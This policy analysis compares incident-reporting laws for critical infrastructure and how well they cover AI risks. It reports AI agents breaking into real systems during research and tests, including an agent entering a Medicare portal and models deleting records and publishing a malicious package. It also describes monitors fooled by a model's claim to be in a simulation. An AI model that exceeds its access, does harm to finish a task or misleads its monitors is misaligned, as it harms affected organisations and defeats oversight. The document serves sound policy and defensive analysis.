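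Operators would have to send the regulator and the NCSC a short notice within 24 hours of learning of an incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. Some incidents would be reportable even if no service had stopped, so a power company might have to report an intruder who had reached its control network but not yet tampered with anything. The existing rules leave a gap for such cases because they mainly cover disruption.

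The Bill would also extend the rules to data centres and companies that manage other organisations' IT, and let regulators designate critical suppliers. The 2024 attack on one supplier, the blood-testing company Synnovis, delayed 11,000 appointments, according to a Commons speech in Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*. As introduced, the Bill would raise the top fine to £17 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

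Data centres and digital and IT management companies would have to warn affected customers too. This could be difficult, because a genuine request to change a password looks much like a phishing message. Business Quarter cites a survey for the email company Exclaimer in which 46% of 1,000 UK adults had doubted whether a message was genuine. Exclaimer has a commercial interest in the problem, but its advice to agree on a trusted channel before an incident takes little effort to follow.

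AI entered the debate through amendments. In February 2026 the opposition MP Ben Spencer proposed that incident reports should state whether a machine-learning system had failed in a way not seen before in that sector, according to TheyWorkForYou's *Clause 15* (2026). The wording covered failures that staff had caught in time. A regulator could have used such reports to warn other operators about a faulty model before it did damage.

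Later proposals focused more on the companies that make or supply AI. MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026) describes an August list of amendments under which regulated AI services would have to prove that they could neither carry out nor support attacks on critical infrastructure. No capable model could meet this requirement if read literally, because no finite set of tests can prove that a model will never help an attacker. Howse's *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (2026) reports that by September ministers were considering a power to limit who can use an AI system that seriously threatens national security.

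On 19 October the government tabled an amendment meant to help it learn how AI-related cyber incidents happen and prevent them from recurring. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that secondary legislation and a consultation with industry would follow, so the details may take a long time to settle. Smith (2026) objects in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. The objection has some merit, because Parliament would be granting the power before it knew how ministers meant to use it. But an investigator who can examine only the victim's computers may never learn why an AI agent acted as it did.

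### Australia, Singapore and Japan

Australia's law combines reporting with planning. Those responsible for many types of critical asset must keep a written programme for managing risks, including cyber risks, and the most important assets can face extra duties, such as running exercises. Although the penalty for failing to file a report is small, the government can, as a last resort, step in during a serious attack and have the Australian Signals Directorate act on an operator's systems.

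Singapore's law covers fewer systems but regulates them more strictly. Owners must follow binding codes, assess their risks and pay for regular audits. The two-hour reporting limit is short enough to be useful against AI agents, since the fastest ARTEX intrusions took less than three hours. It also means the first report will often contain little more than notice that something is wrong.

Besides requiring incident reports, Japan's 2025 law lets the government analyse certain data about communications that involve foreign countries, and lets the police and the Self-Defense Forces break into attackers' servers to disable them. An independent commission normally has to approve such an operation first, but in an emergency officials can act and inform it afterwards. The law takes effect in stages, with full operation planned for 2027. Disabling one server may stop a human gang for days, but attackers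 who run copied AI tools can quickly start again on a rented machine elsewhere.

### What the AI Act covers, and when

The EU's AI Act is the main law that directly covers AI in infrastructure. Under its infrastructure heading, the Act treats AI as high-risk if it serves as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure or road traffic, or in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. A safety component is a part that has a safety function, or whose failure would endanger people or property. The European Commission's description is broader, and calls AI systems used in critical infrastructure high-risk.

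A model that sets the chlorine dose at a waterworks would probably qualify, since a wrong dose can make people ill, but one that predicts next month's electricity bill would not. The Act's preamble also excludes components used only for cybersecurity, such as a program that sorts security alerts. The heading does not mention wastewater, the least mature sector in ENISA's comparison.

The maker of a high-risk system must manage its risks, use suitable training data, document how it works, build in logging, and make human oversight possible. It must also show that the system is accurate and secure. The operator must use the system as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it, and keep its logs. Much of this resembles CISA's advice on AI in plants, but companies that break these rules face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

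These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since 27 July, postponed them for infrastructure to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). Technical standards for these systems were late, and the delay gives companies 16 more months to comply. But until then, a water company can buy a dosing model whose maker has no duty under the Act to test it for rare storms or include a way for staff to override it.

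Other laws fill part of the gap. NIS2 still requires the company to protect the model from tampering, and water quality law applies to the tap water. The AI Act's rules for the most capable general-purpose models are also in force. ENISA notes that the EU can fine developers of these models up to 3% of worldwide turnover and, in extreme cases, have a model withdrawn. But those rules would not apply to a small model that a supplier trained only to dose chlorine.

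The postponement could also have effects after December 2027. A system already on the market by the start date generally comes under the high-risk duties only if its design later changes significantly. Systems for public authorities also have a later deadline. Plants keep equipment for decades, so a private operator that installs a model in November 2027 might run it for years without these protections.

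### The American reporting law

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, partly in response to the Colonial Pipeline attack. Operators will have to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it. These requirements won't apply until CISA issues a final rule that defines who must report and which incidents count.

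CISA proposed a cyber incident reporting rule for critical infrastructure in April 2024 and missed the legal deadline of October 2025 for finishing it. In July 2026 it was aiming to finish in September. *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (SC Media, 2026) links some of the delay to a shutdown of the Department of Homeland Security. The rule went to the White House for review on 1 October and was still there on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). For now, only civilian federal agencies have to report incidents to CISA.

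The draft final rule is not public. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) says it is unclear how much CISA changed after companies objected to the scope, deadlines and paperwork. The 2024 proposal would have covered about 316,000 organisations, including water systems that serve more than 3,300 people but not the roughly 45,000 smaller ones. Exempting small systems makes sense, because a waterworks with five employees needs them at the pumps during an attack rather than filing reports. But CISA could miss the early signs of a campaign that begins with small, poorly protected sites.

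Companies also complain about duplication. *CIRCIA Harmonization*, by the consultancy Ampyx Cyber, explains that a utility may owe reports on a single incident to several federal agencies, each with its own deadline and definitions. A publicly traded power company may have to report a serious attack within an hour under grid reliability standards, and tell investors within four business days of deciding that it is financially important. The national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, has defended the rule, saying that "a lot of attention" had gone into fitting it to existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). Operators cannot check this until they see the text.

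### One poisoned model under two laws

Suppose a company supplies water to 200,000 people and uses a model to set the chlorine dose. An attacker logs in with a contractor's stolen password and alters the river readings that the model learns from. After a storm, the model keeps the dose too low. At noon on Monday the company tells customers to boil their water. At 3 p.m. on Wednesday, investigators discover that someone changed the readings.

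If the company is in the EU, the harm to customers is enough to trigger the NIS2 reporting deadlines. The company must send an early warning by noon on Tuesday, saying whether it suspects a malicious act, and a fuller notification by noon on Thursday. It must then send a final report within a month, giving the likely root cause. That report should also include the altered readings.

Under the 2024 CIRCIA proposal, a reportable event must be a "cyber incident", which the law limits to events that occur "without lawful authority". On Monday, an American company might reasonably think that a sensor had failed. If it first comes to believe on Wednesday afternoon that there was an intruder, it has until 3 p.m. on Saturday to report, just over four days after the European deadline for an early warning. The American report would probably be more useful. The European warning might report only that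 chlorine was low for unknown reasons, though even that could help if three other waterworks with the same contractor had sent similar warnings.

The results differ more when one fact changes:

| What happens | CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | NIS2 |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker poisons the data and customers have to boil their water | Report | Report |
| An attacker poisons the data, but staff find it before the dose changes | Probably no report, unless the damage to the data is itself substantial | Report if the tampering could have caused severe disruption |
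| No attacker is involved; an AI agent with permission to change the dose sets it too low | Doubtful | Report |

The second case depends on whether an event has to cause harm or only be capable of it. NIS2 includes incidents capable of causing severe disruption, though reporting is voluntary if the operator stopped the event before it compromised anything. One proposal in UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, a list of Lords amendments, would narrow "incident" from events capable of having an adverse effect to those likely to have one. The narrower wording would save work, but a regulator would hear less about poisoned models that operators caught by luck.

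In the third case, the operator gave the agent permission to change the dose, so it is hard to say that the agent acted without lawful authority. The proposal covers cyber incidents with serious effects whatever their cause, but that does not settle whether this event is a cyber incident. The argument for reporting it would be stronger if the agent had used a password nobody gave it. The Australian and Singaporean laws raise a similar problem because they define incidents as involving unauthorised acts or acts without lawful authority. CISA could remove the doubt with one sentence in its final rule, if the statute allows it, or invite voluntary reports of such cases.

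CISA announced a new voluntary incident reporting form on 9 November. Mascellino reports that it covers whether an incident involved malware, social engineering, hacking techniques or an insider threat. A misbehaving AI agent fits none of these well, except perhaps as an unusual insider, so the form does not obviously help with reporting one. It also records attackers' behaviour in standard terms, which should help CISA spot when several victims are describing the same campaign.

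### More reports than agencies can handle

ENISA warns that incidents may surge in several places at once and exceed the capacity of national authorities. NIS2 requires more organisations to report incidents just as AI increases the number of attacks. When every report meets the legal threshold, agencies can no longer use it to decide which victim to help first.

Japan's privacy regulator received fewer than seven breach reports a day in the spring and about 52 a day in October. If each report took an analyst half a day, the number of full-time analysts needed would have risen from about three to 26, and an agency cannot hire and train 23 analysts in a month.

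ENISA wants governments to plan for extra staff in a surge, decide in advance which cases come first, include industry in their crisis plans, and rehearse several incidents at once. It also wants national teams to scan critical infrastructure for weaknesses themselves. This could reduce their workload, since disconnecting an exposed controller from the internet is much less work than investigating an attack on it. ENISA says it may need more capacity itself to handle a wave of newly found flaws.

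AI could sort incident reports as it does a hospital's security alerts, but errors would do more harm. A model might rank a short, badly written report from a village waterworks below a polished one from a bank. Agencies could reduce this risk by having a person read every report that mentions physical equipment.

Britain's NCSC is in a better position than many agencies, but it already has to choose which cases to support. In the year to August 2026, the number of cases it supported was less than a fifth of the number of reports it received, though many of the other reports may have needed no help. The new law would send it more reports, including some about intrusions that have not yet disrupted any services. Its budget is hard to judge because it is part of GCHQ, and the government publishes a combined figure for the intelligence agencies. Regulators would have a clearer source of money.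 UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill Explanatory Notes* (2025) list a power for regulators to impose charges, so the companies they supervise could pay for more of the work.

### CISA's smaller workforce

CISA's staff fell from about 3,400 to about 2,400 during 2025, a loss of roughly 30%. Many employees left through buyouts and early retirement. The White House's 2026 budget request also proposed cutting the agency's funding by nearly $500 million, or about a sixth. Congress decides the actual amount, so the request is better evidence of the administration's priorities than of what CISA could spend.

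The administration said the cuts would return CISA to its core mission of protecting federal networks and critical infrastructure, and would end waste and work on disinformation that it considered political. Only a small part of the agency worked on disinformation, so ending that work could not by itself account for a thousand departures. The 2024 reporting proposal would cover about 130 organisations for each of CISA's 2,400 employees, most of whom do jobs other than handling incident reports.

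By September 2026 the agency was hiring again, finishing the reporting rule, and setting up a new structure for working with industry (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). New staff will help, but they can't immediately replace people who knew which engineer to call at a particular utility.

CISA also plans to hire advisers with broad infrastructure security knowledge rather than sector specialists because its resources are limited, Geller reported on 16 September in *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts*. The acting director, Nick Andersen, told reporters that the agency needs staff who can "pivot from day to day".

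There is a good case for CISA using generalist advisers. An AI agent can attack a hospital one day and a waterworks the next through the same flawed login page, and the same adviser could help both. A specialist in dams may have little to do in a week when attackers are targeting hospitals. But a generalist may not know which equipment can be shut down safely. The Department of Energy might supply that knowledge for energy, and the EPA for water. CISA has no other lead agency to ask in the eight sectors it leads itself, which include dams, chemicals and nuclear power. It could reduce this problem by keeping a few specialists for those sectors and sending generalists on most visits.

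### The legal and financial basis for sharing warnings

Companies share many warnings voluntarily. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects them from some lawsuits when they share technical signs of an attack with the government or each other. Congress let the law lapse at the end of September 2025, restored it about six weeks later, and chose short extensions over a permanent renewal. A company that finds an AI agent in its network may need to warn others within hours, and it will lose some of that time if its lawyers first have to check whether the law is still in force.

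Mascellino explains that a programme for critical infrastructure information can separately protect voluntary reports to CISA from public disclosure. This helps a utility that fears embarrassment or does not want attackers to read about its weaknesses.

Funding for passing warnings to small public bodies has also shrunk. For years the federal government helped pay for the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center, a non-profit service that monitors threats for state and local governments and many of the utilities they own. That funding ended on 30 September 2025, and the centre began charging for membership. CISA said it would support these bodies directly with grants, free tools and expert advice. That could work for a city with its own security team, but a town that relied on the centre to watch its network now has to pay the membership fee or persuade CISA, which has fewer staff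 than before, to take over the work.

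## How far agency planning covers the risks frontier developers report

Incident reporting laws mostly require the victim to report, which only works if the victim knows about the incident. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian Medicare data portal, and the government did not find out until September. The agent was doing research that OpenAI had assigned to it, so there was no criminal gang or hostile state to look for. Frontier developers now report several risks that start inside an AI company, and infrastructure agencies have only begun to plan for them.

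### Five risks and who covers them

The largest developers publish safety frameworks that list the capabilities they consider most dangerous and what they will do if a model reaches them. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework tracked cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and AI that improves itself. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 also covered models that might interfere with people's attempts to direct or shut them down. Developers also worry that someone could steal a model's weights and run the model without its safeguards. Independent evaluators such as AISI and METR test for many of the same dangers.

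| Risk | Published assessment or guidance | Exercise or response plan |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level cyberattack | Forecasts and alerts from the NCSC, CISA, the FBI and others | CISA's AI exercises of 2024; ordinary cyber response plans |
| Help with biological or chemical weapons | A DHS report of 2024; part of Britain's *Chronic Risks Analysis* | General health and chemical emergency plans; none apparent for AI |
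| Theft of model weights | International guidelines for AI developers since 2023 | None apparent |
| Agents acting outside their instructions | Guidance for users of agents (May 2026) and for developers (October 2026) | Under study in Britain and Australia |
| Loss of human control | Partly covered by the October 2026 guidance; Britain lists it in a separate AI risk register | None apparent |

"None apparent" refers to public documents. Governments keep some emergency plans classified, and outsiders cannot judge how good those are or whether they exist.

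Agencies cover cyberattacks best, but mainly through forecasts and warnings. CISA ran its first exercise for an AI security incident in June 2024, with more than 50 experts from government and industry. At that time, no model could complete AISI's simulated attacks on its own, so the exercise is a poor guide to how agencies would cope now.

Biological and chemical weapons fall mostly to health ministries and weapons specialists, who work separately from the cybersecurity agencies. This division makes sense because hospitals treat poisoned patients the same way whether or not a chatbot helped the poisoner. But AI could change how often such attacks happen and how many occur at once, and a plan that assumes one outbreak in one city may not provide enough beds or medicine for three outbreaks. Developers consider this misuse a current concern. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*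 (2026) lists biological misuse among seven kinds of malicious activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

Loss of human control is the hardest of the five risks to plan for, partly because the term covers so much. At the mild end, a developer cannot immediately stop one of its agents. At the extreme end, AI systems permanently escape human control, and a water utility could do little about that. Agencies could still plan for the mild end by deciding who can ask a data centre to cut off an agent, and how quickly. The British government lists loss-of-control scenarios separately from the National Risk Register, so a power company will not find them there.

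### The Medicare breach

Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the Australian incident from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister tabled in parliament. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked a public model's usual safeguards, to research medical spending. Early on 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then broke into a statistics portal belonging to Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data.

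OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen personal information or patient-level records. The agent also accessed three other systems that month, according to Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

It took 92 days for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office and the officials who coordinate the national response:

| Period in 2026 | Days | Position |
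|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 | OpenAI had not yet documented the breach |
| 12 August to 10 September | 29 | OpenAI knew, but had not told Services Australia |
| 10 to 19 September | 9 | The news was making its way through the government |

OpenAI was responsible for about 90% of the delay. It found the breach only when it reviewed what it called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", which suggests nobody was watching this agent closely at the time. The 29 days after the discovery are harder to excuse because the company already knew which portal its agent had entered.

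OpenAI then sent its warning at 2.42 a.m. to an inbox for security tips from the public. Staff first saw it almost 36 hours later, during a daily check, and confirmed on 15 September that the portal had a flaw.

On 24 July, Australia's cybersecurity agency, the Australian Signals Directorate, published a notice about an incident that posed the same kind of danger. OpenAI models under test had accessed Hugging Face, a platform that AI researchers use. An OpenAI agent had entered an Australian government portal five weeks earlier, but the government did not hear about it until seven weeks after the notice.

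OpenAI apologised and called the Medicare breach "a new kind of cyber incident" in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach "completely unacceptable" but described its direct effects as minor.

### Claude in real systems

Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude models entered real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. The company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the same outside firm built all four tests. Claude's instructions described the tests as simulations without internet access, but a setup error had left Claude connected.

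In one case, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then accessed a security company's database. An internal research model broke into other organisations' accounts but stopped when it identified them as real. The fourth case, from January 2026, involved an early version of Opus 4.6.

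Anthropic says it has notified all affected parties. It published three of the cases on 30 July and later signed an agreement for METR to investigate all four independently. It is unclear whether the company warned any national cybersecurity agency before publishing.

Anthropic first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but changed its mind after studying them further. It concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and had been willing to do harm to finish a task. When Anthropic recreated the Mythos 5 case in a simulation, the model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. That is an improvement, but a tester who makes a similar setup error still cannot rely on the model to stop.

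These cases fall well short of the extreme forms of loss of control. Anthropic found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, pursued goals of their own or tried to hide what they did.

Government testers have had the same problem. On 4 August, AISI reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during an AISI test, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). AISI had given the model internet access on purpose.

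Tests in which models attack simulated industrial plants need particular care. AISI's Cooling Tower range imitates industrial equipment, and developers may have similar ranges. If a setup error connected such a test to the internet, the model could mistake a real waterworks for part of the exercise, much as Opus 4.7 mistook a real company for a fictional one. No such case is publicly known, but many real industrial controllers are exposed to the internet.

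### Would existing plans have worked?

The Australian government asked its own departments to review how it had handled the Medicare breach. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, found that existing processes work well for malicious attacks but are "not designed to identify and respond to novel incidents of this kind". Officials were unsure how new this incident was, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy and regulation.

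Some of the delay had more ordinary causes. A system in which a serious warning can go unread for 36 hours will be late to respond to any kind of flaw. In 2024 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) had already found that Services Australia's arrangements for managing cyber incidents were only "partly effective", Information Age reported. Services Australia agreed to the auditors' ten recommendations, according to ANAO. A separate inbox for AI developers, with someone on duty at night, would have shortened the delay by several days and required no new theory of AI incidents.

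Much of a normal response plan would still apply to the companies that Claude entered. They have to shut the intruder out, replace stolen passwords and restore deleted records, whether the intruder was a person or an AI. The Hugging Face incident supports this. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who said OpenAI did not notice its agent's attack until well after the threat was under control and the FBI knew about it. A well-staffed technology company could apparently contain the agent without its developer's help, but a village waterworks probably could not.

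Ordinary plans are weaker on finding and contacting the source. An agency cannot stop a criminal gang by calling it, but a developer can switch off its own agent and then search its records for other victims. Each agency therefore needs a round-the-clock contact at every major developer. Each developer needs an equivalent contact in every country, and a public inbox is not enough.

Agencies also need to avoid blaming the wrong party. An AI agent's intrusion into a grid company during a period of international tension may look like a state attack, especially if investigators have never considered that an American company's test could be the cause. A response plan could require investigators to check with the main developers before the government accuses anyone. For this to help, developers would have to search their records within hours, whereas OpenAI took weeks.

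In the Medicare case, OpenAI knew about the breach but had no clear legal duty to tell the Australian government, and Services Australia could not report it because it did not know. The review recommends that the government consider mandatory reporting by AI developers within a fixed time, including of misaligned behaviour. The government has accepted all 18 recommendations and plans AI legislation in 2027, with a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to report incidents "rapidly".

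Two of the recommendations conflict. One is that officials look at legal protections for developers that disclose incidents and near misses. The other, according to Bot Mutiny, is that they consider a criminal offence of "failure to prevent" for a company whose model causes harm that the company did not take reasonable steps to stop. A company that fears prosecution may withhold a warning on its lawyers' advice while the victim remains exposed. The government could reduce this conflict by barring the use in court of what a company discloses in a warning given promptly, while still allowing prosecutors to build a case from other evidence.

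### What American agencies now ask of developers

In October 2026 the American agencies NIST, NSA and CISA responded to the summer's incidents with *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026). The document is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. It covers "SI control incidents" (SI is the administration's term for AI), in which an agent takes significant actions that neither its operator nor an attacker told it to take, and those actions break limits the operator set. A near miss is an event that could easily have become one of these incidents.

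This definition fills a gap in the reporting laws. The agencies explain that a computer system is the target of a cybersecurity incident, whereas an AI system is the source of a control incident, which need not involve hacking. One of their examples is an agent that moves physical equipment without authorisation, which would cover an AI agent that sets a chlorine dose outside its permitted limits.

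Under the ten practices, developers should give agents no more access than their tasks need, watch for unexpected activity, decide in advance when to shut a test down, keep the evidence, make sure the agent is contained before they restart, and tell affected parties and the government. Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, reports that the agencies want senior executives to take part in decisions to pause or restart a project.

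The agencies also want people, as well as AI systems, to test the controls, and they have good reason. METR's president told Congress that developers rely almost entirely on AI to monitor models under test because the records are too large for people to read. Anthropic tested AI monitors that read a model's reasoning. These monitors would have let the Mythos 5 case through because they treated as true the model's claim that it was in a simulation.

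People cannot simply take over this work. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records for further incidents, and an automatic filter selected 9.2 million for Claude to examine more closely. At five minutes per record, reviewing those 9.2 million would take about 400 people a full year. Human reviewers can therefore check only samples and the most worrying cases, so developers still have to isolate their tests from the internet.

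The practices are voluntary, so a developer that ignored the advice to notify the government would break no rule unless some other law applied. CISA helped define the term "control incident" in October, but its November reporting form has no obvious place to report one.

NSA (2026) encourages all organisations that use AI, which would include infrastructure operators, to adopt the practices. A small utility cannot follow most of them, because it cannot build a monitored test environment or shut down a model that runs on a supplier's computers. It could still adopt the definitions and record each time an AI tool did something nobody had asked for.

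### Copied and stolen models

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and CISA said in an advisory that China-based companies were conducting "industrial-scale distillation campaigns" against American AI companies. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on another model's answers. With enough good answers, the new model can learn some of the same skills at a fraction of the original cost.

A company that distils a model gets an imperfect imitation of it, whereas a thief who steals the weights gets an exact copy. Developers protect weights by restricting access to the computers that store them, but to prevent distillation they have to recognise suspicious customers among millions of ordinary ones who ask many of the same questions.

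Agencies have published advice on protecting models for some years. In 2023, US and British agencies issued joint guidelines on secure AI development, mainly for providers of AI systems (CISA, 2023). In April 2024, the NSA and its partners advised organisations deploying AI to isolate the storage that holds a model's weights.

This guidance covers how AI companies can prevent theft of model weights, but operators also need to know what to do if prevention fails. In their plans, operators assume a gap of some months between the release of a restricted frontier model and the arrival of an open-weight model with similar abilities. If someone stole the weights and published them, that gap could disappear overnight. Infrastructure agencies could prepare an alert in advance that tells operators which connections to cut first and which patches to install sooner, but none appears to have published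 one.

### Are AI laboratories critical infrastructure?

Data centres increasingly count as critical infrastructure. Britain gave them that status in September 2024, and its pending bill would put security duties on them. The EU's NIS2 directive covers data centres and cloud companies under digital infrastructure, and Australian law has a sector for data storage and processing. Australia's planned 2027 laws may tighten oversight of data centres further, according to The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI* (2026). The US has no separate sector for data centres, although many serve companies in the information technology and communications sectors.

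The status of AI laboratories is less certain because they do not appear by name in the American, British or European lists of sectors. Some could fall under existing categories, such as those in NIS2 for commercial research organisations and cloud services, but NIS2's rules for these categories were not designed around frontier models.

The case for designating AI laboratories as critical infrastructure grows stronger as operators depend more on them. If hospitals use a model to sort security alerts, an outage at the developer weakens the defences of all of them at once. Designation in the US would give laboratories a lead agency and a regular channel for warnings, but not binding security rules. It could also bring them government help against foreign spies.

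Adding frontier laboratories to the list of critical infrastructure would not be enough, because critical infrastructure rules mainly protect the public from losing a service, and a laboratory can also do harm while its service is running normally. The agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face, for example, were working normally.

CISA's lapsed standards for chemical plants offer a better precedent. They applied to a plant because of what attackers could do with the chemicals it held, even if nobody depended on its products. Rules for AI laboratories could similarly depend on what their models can do, and cover both model theft and the escape of an agent. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to require developers, hosting companies and users to secure the systems they control. Such a rule would suit OpenAI, which can afford to comply more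 easily than a small competitor, but its own incidents are good evidence that the rule is necessary.

### When many operators rely on one model

The withdrawal of Anthropic's two models in June 2026 showed that many defenders can lose the same tool on the same day. Other shared failures are harder to notice. A supplier's update might make a model worse at recognising one kind of attack, or one hidden instruction might work against every tool built on the same model.

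Suppose 200 waterworks each use an AI model, and each has a 1% chance a year of a serious failure in that model. On average, two waterworks have a failure each year, whether they use different models or the same one. The difference is in how many fail together:

| Invented arrangement | Average failures per year | Chance that more than ten fail in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Unrelated models that fail independently | 2 | About 1 in 100,000 |
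| One shared model whose failures affect everyone | 2 | 1 in 100 |

If each of 200 waterworks has a 1% chance a year of needing help, independently of the others, a region with enough spare engineers to help ten at once will almost always have enough. If the same event would affect them all, there is a 1% chance each year that all 200 will need help together. Each waterworks would find the same 1% risk in its own assessment in both cases, so none of them could discover the problem alone.

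Buying from two suppliers may not solve this, because a utility could pay one company to sort its alerts and another to check its software without knowing that both products use the same frontier model. Operators could ask each supplier which model it uses and what happens when that model is unavailable. A regulator could combine the answers and look for models that too many operators share.

Existing exercises test some of the risks of operators relying on the same suppliers. CISA's large Cyber Storm exercise in 2024 simulated attacks on cloud services, which many operators share, and the Bank of England may give more weight to shared suppliers in its stress tests. No public exercise appears to test what happens when an AI model used by many infrastructure operators suddenly becomes unavailable or starts giving bad answers.

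In an inexpensive first exercise, twenty operators could switch off for one day every tool that relies on one chosen model, and record what their staff could no longer do. On another day, the organisers could feed false results into a copy of each operator's alert system and measure how long staff took to notice. The second exercise would probably teach them more, because an outage is obvious but a wrong answer may look normal.

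Some advice that does not mention AI would also help. iTnews (2026) reported that Australian guidance in July 2026 called for infrastructure operators to be ready to isolate their systems for three months. A plant that can run in isolation that long can also run without an externally hosted AI model, unless its staff have come to depend on the model for daily work.

### How serious is the gap?

Those who consider the gap serious can point to the number of incidents. Johnson reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all said their models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations or websites in 2026. Many of the companies' researchers think there could have been hundreds or even thousands of similar escapes, Johnson adds. That estimate is speculative, and Anthropic's search of 481 million records found no other case as severe as its four incidents, but other companies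 may not have searched as widely.

The public also depends on developers to disclose what they find. According to Nolan (2026), OpenAI failed to disclose that a group of its agents had taken over a German wiki site, and confirmed it only after Reuters reported it. An agency cannot estimate how often AI agents act outside their permitted limits from the cases that companies choose to publish or journalists happen to uncover.

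Many official assessments still treat AI mainly as a tool for attackers. *Critical Infrastructure AI Threat Rises in Australia* (Mills, 2026) reports that Australia's 2026 review of infrastructure risks calls AI a "dominant threat multiplier". This description fits a criminal using an AI agent, but not an agent that enters a government portal to get statistics for its task. The Medicare review goes further and says AI will change the likelihood and severity of many hazards besides cyberattacks, so the agencies that lead on each hazard need to revisit their plans.

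The main reply is that resilience measures work whatever the cause of an incident. Neither a criminal nor a laboratory's stray agent can reach a controller without an internet connection, and tested backups can restore records that either one deletes. Experts quoted in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) say that established security and policy measures can largely control AI agents. iTnews' *Gov urges agencies to fix security basics before buying into frontier AI* quotes similar Australian government advice that agencies do not need the most advanced models to stay protected.

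This reply is convincing for much of the damage an agent could do, but resilience is less help in detecting an incident. The Medicare portal kept running, so no backup or emergency generator would have alerted anyone. Resilience also can't show an individual operator that the same agent has visited 20 others. To learn of such incidents, agencies need prompt information from developers.

AISI and its American counterpart fill another part of the gap by testing models for several of the five risks, sometimes before release. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* reports that American testers had earlier found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's models, and that the company then fixed the weaknesses. These specialist bodies understand frontier models much better than a water regulator does. But a test before release would not have prevented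 the Medicare breach, which involved an internal agent, and the testers do not restore water supplies. Their findings help operators only if someone turns them into instructions for a plant.

American states have gone further than Congress in regulating developers. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) explains that California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects whistleblowers and requires large frontier developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 15 days. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and sets a shorter reporting limit of 72 hours. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026) reports that a similar Illinois law takes effect at the same time. From 2028, Illinois will be the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

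These laws cover risks that infrastructure law barely addresses, including weapons and loss of control. But SB 53 would probably not have applied to the Medicare breach, a break-in with minor effects at a statistics portal. The law's definition of a critical safety incident mostly requires death, injury or catastrophic harm. It also includes cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

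If the breach had qualified and the reporting period had started on 12 August, OpenAI would have had to report it by 27 August, two weeks before it wrote to Services Australia. A 72-hour limit would have moved the deadline to 15 August. But under SB 53 the report would have gone to California's Office of Emergency Services, which has no particular reason to know which Australian officials to contact. A state law can make a developer look for and report incidents, but getting the warning to a foreign victim would take a further rule or an agreement between governments.

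National rules could deal with some of this. In October 2026, Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds urged the Trump administration to make federal safety standards and independent testing mandatory (Johnson, 2026, *Senators press Trump admin to rally federal government around AI safety, security*). A federal rule could require developers to send their reports to CISA, which already exchanges warnings with its counterparts in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. CISA could pass on the name of the affected organisation the same day and leave the question of blame until the victim had fixed the vulnerability.
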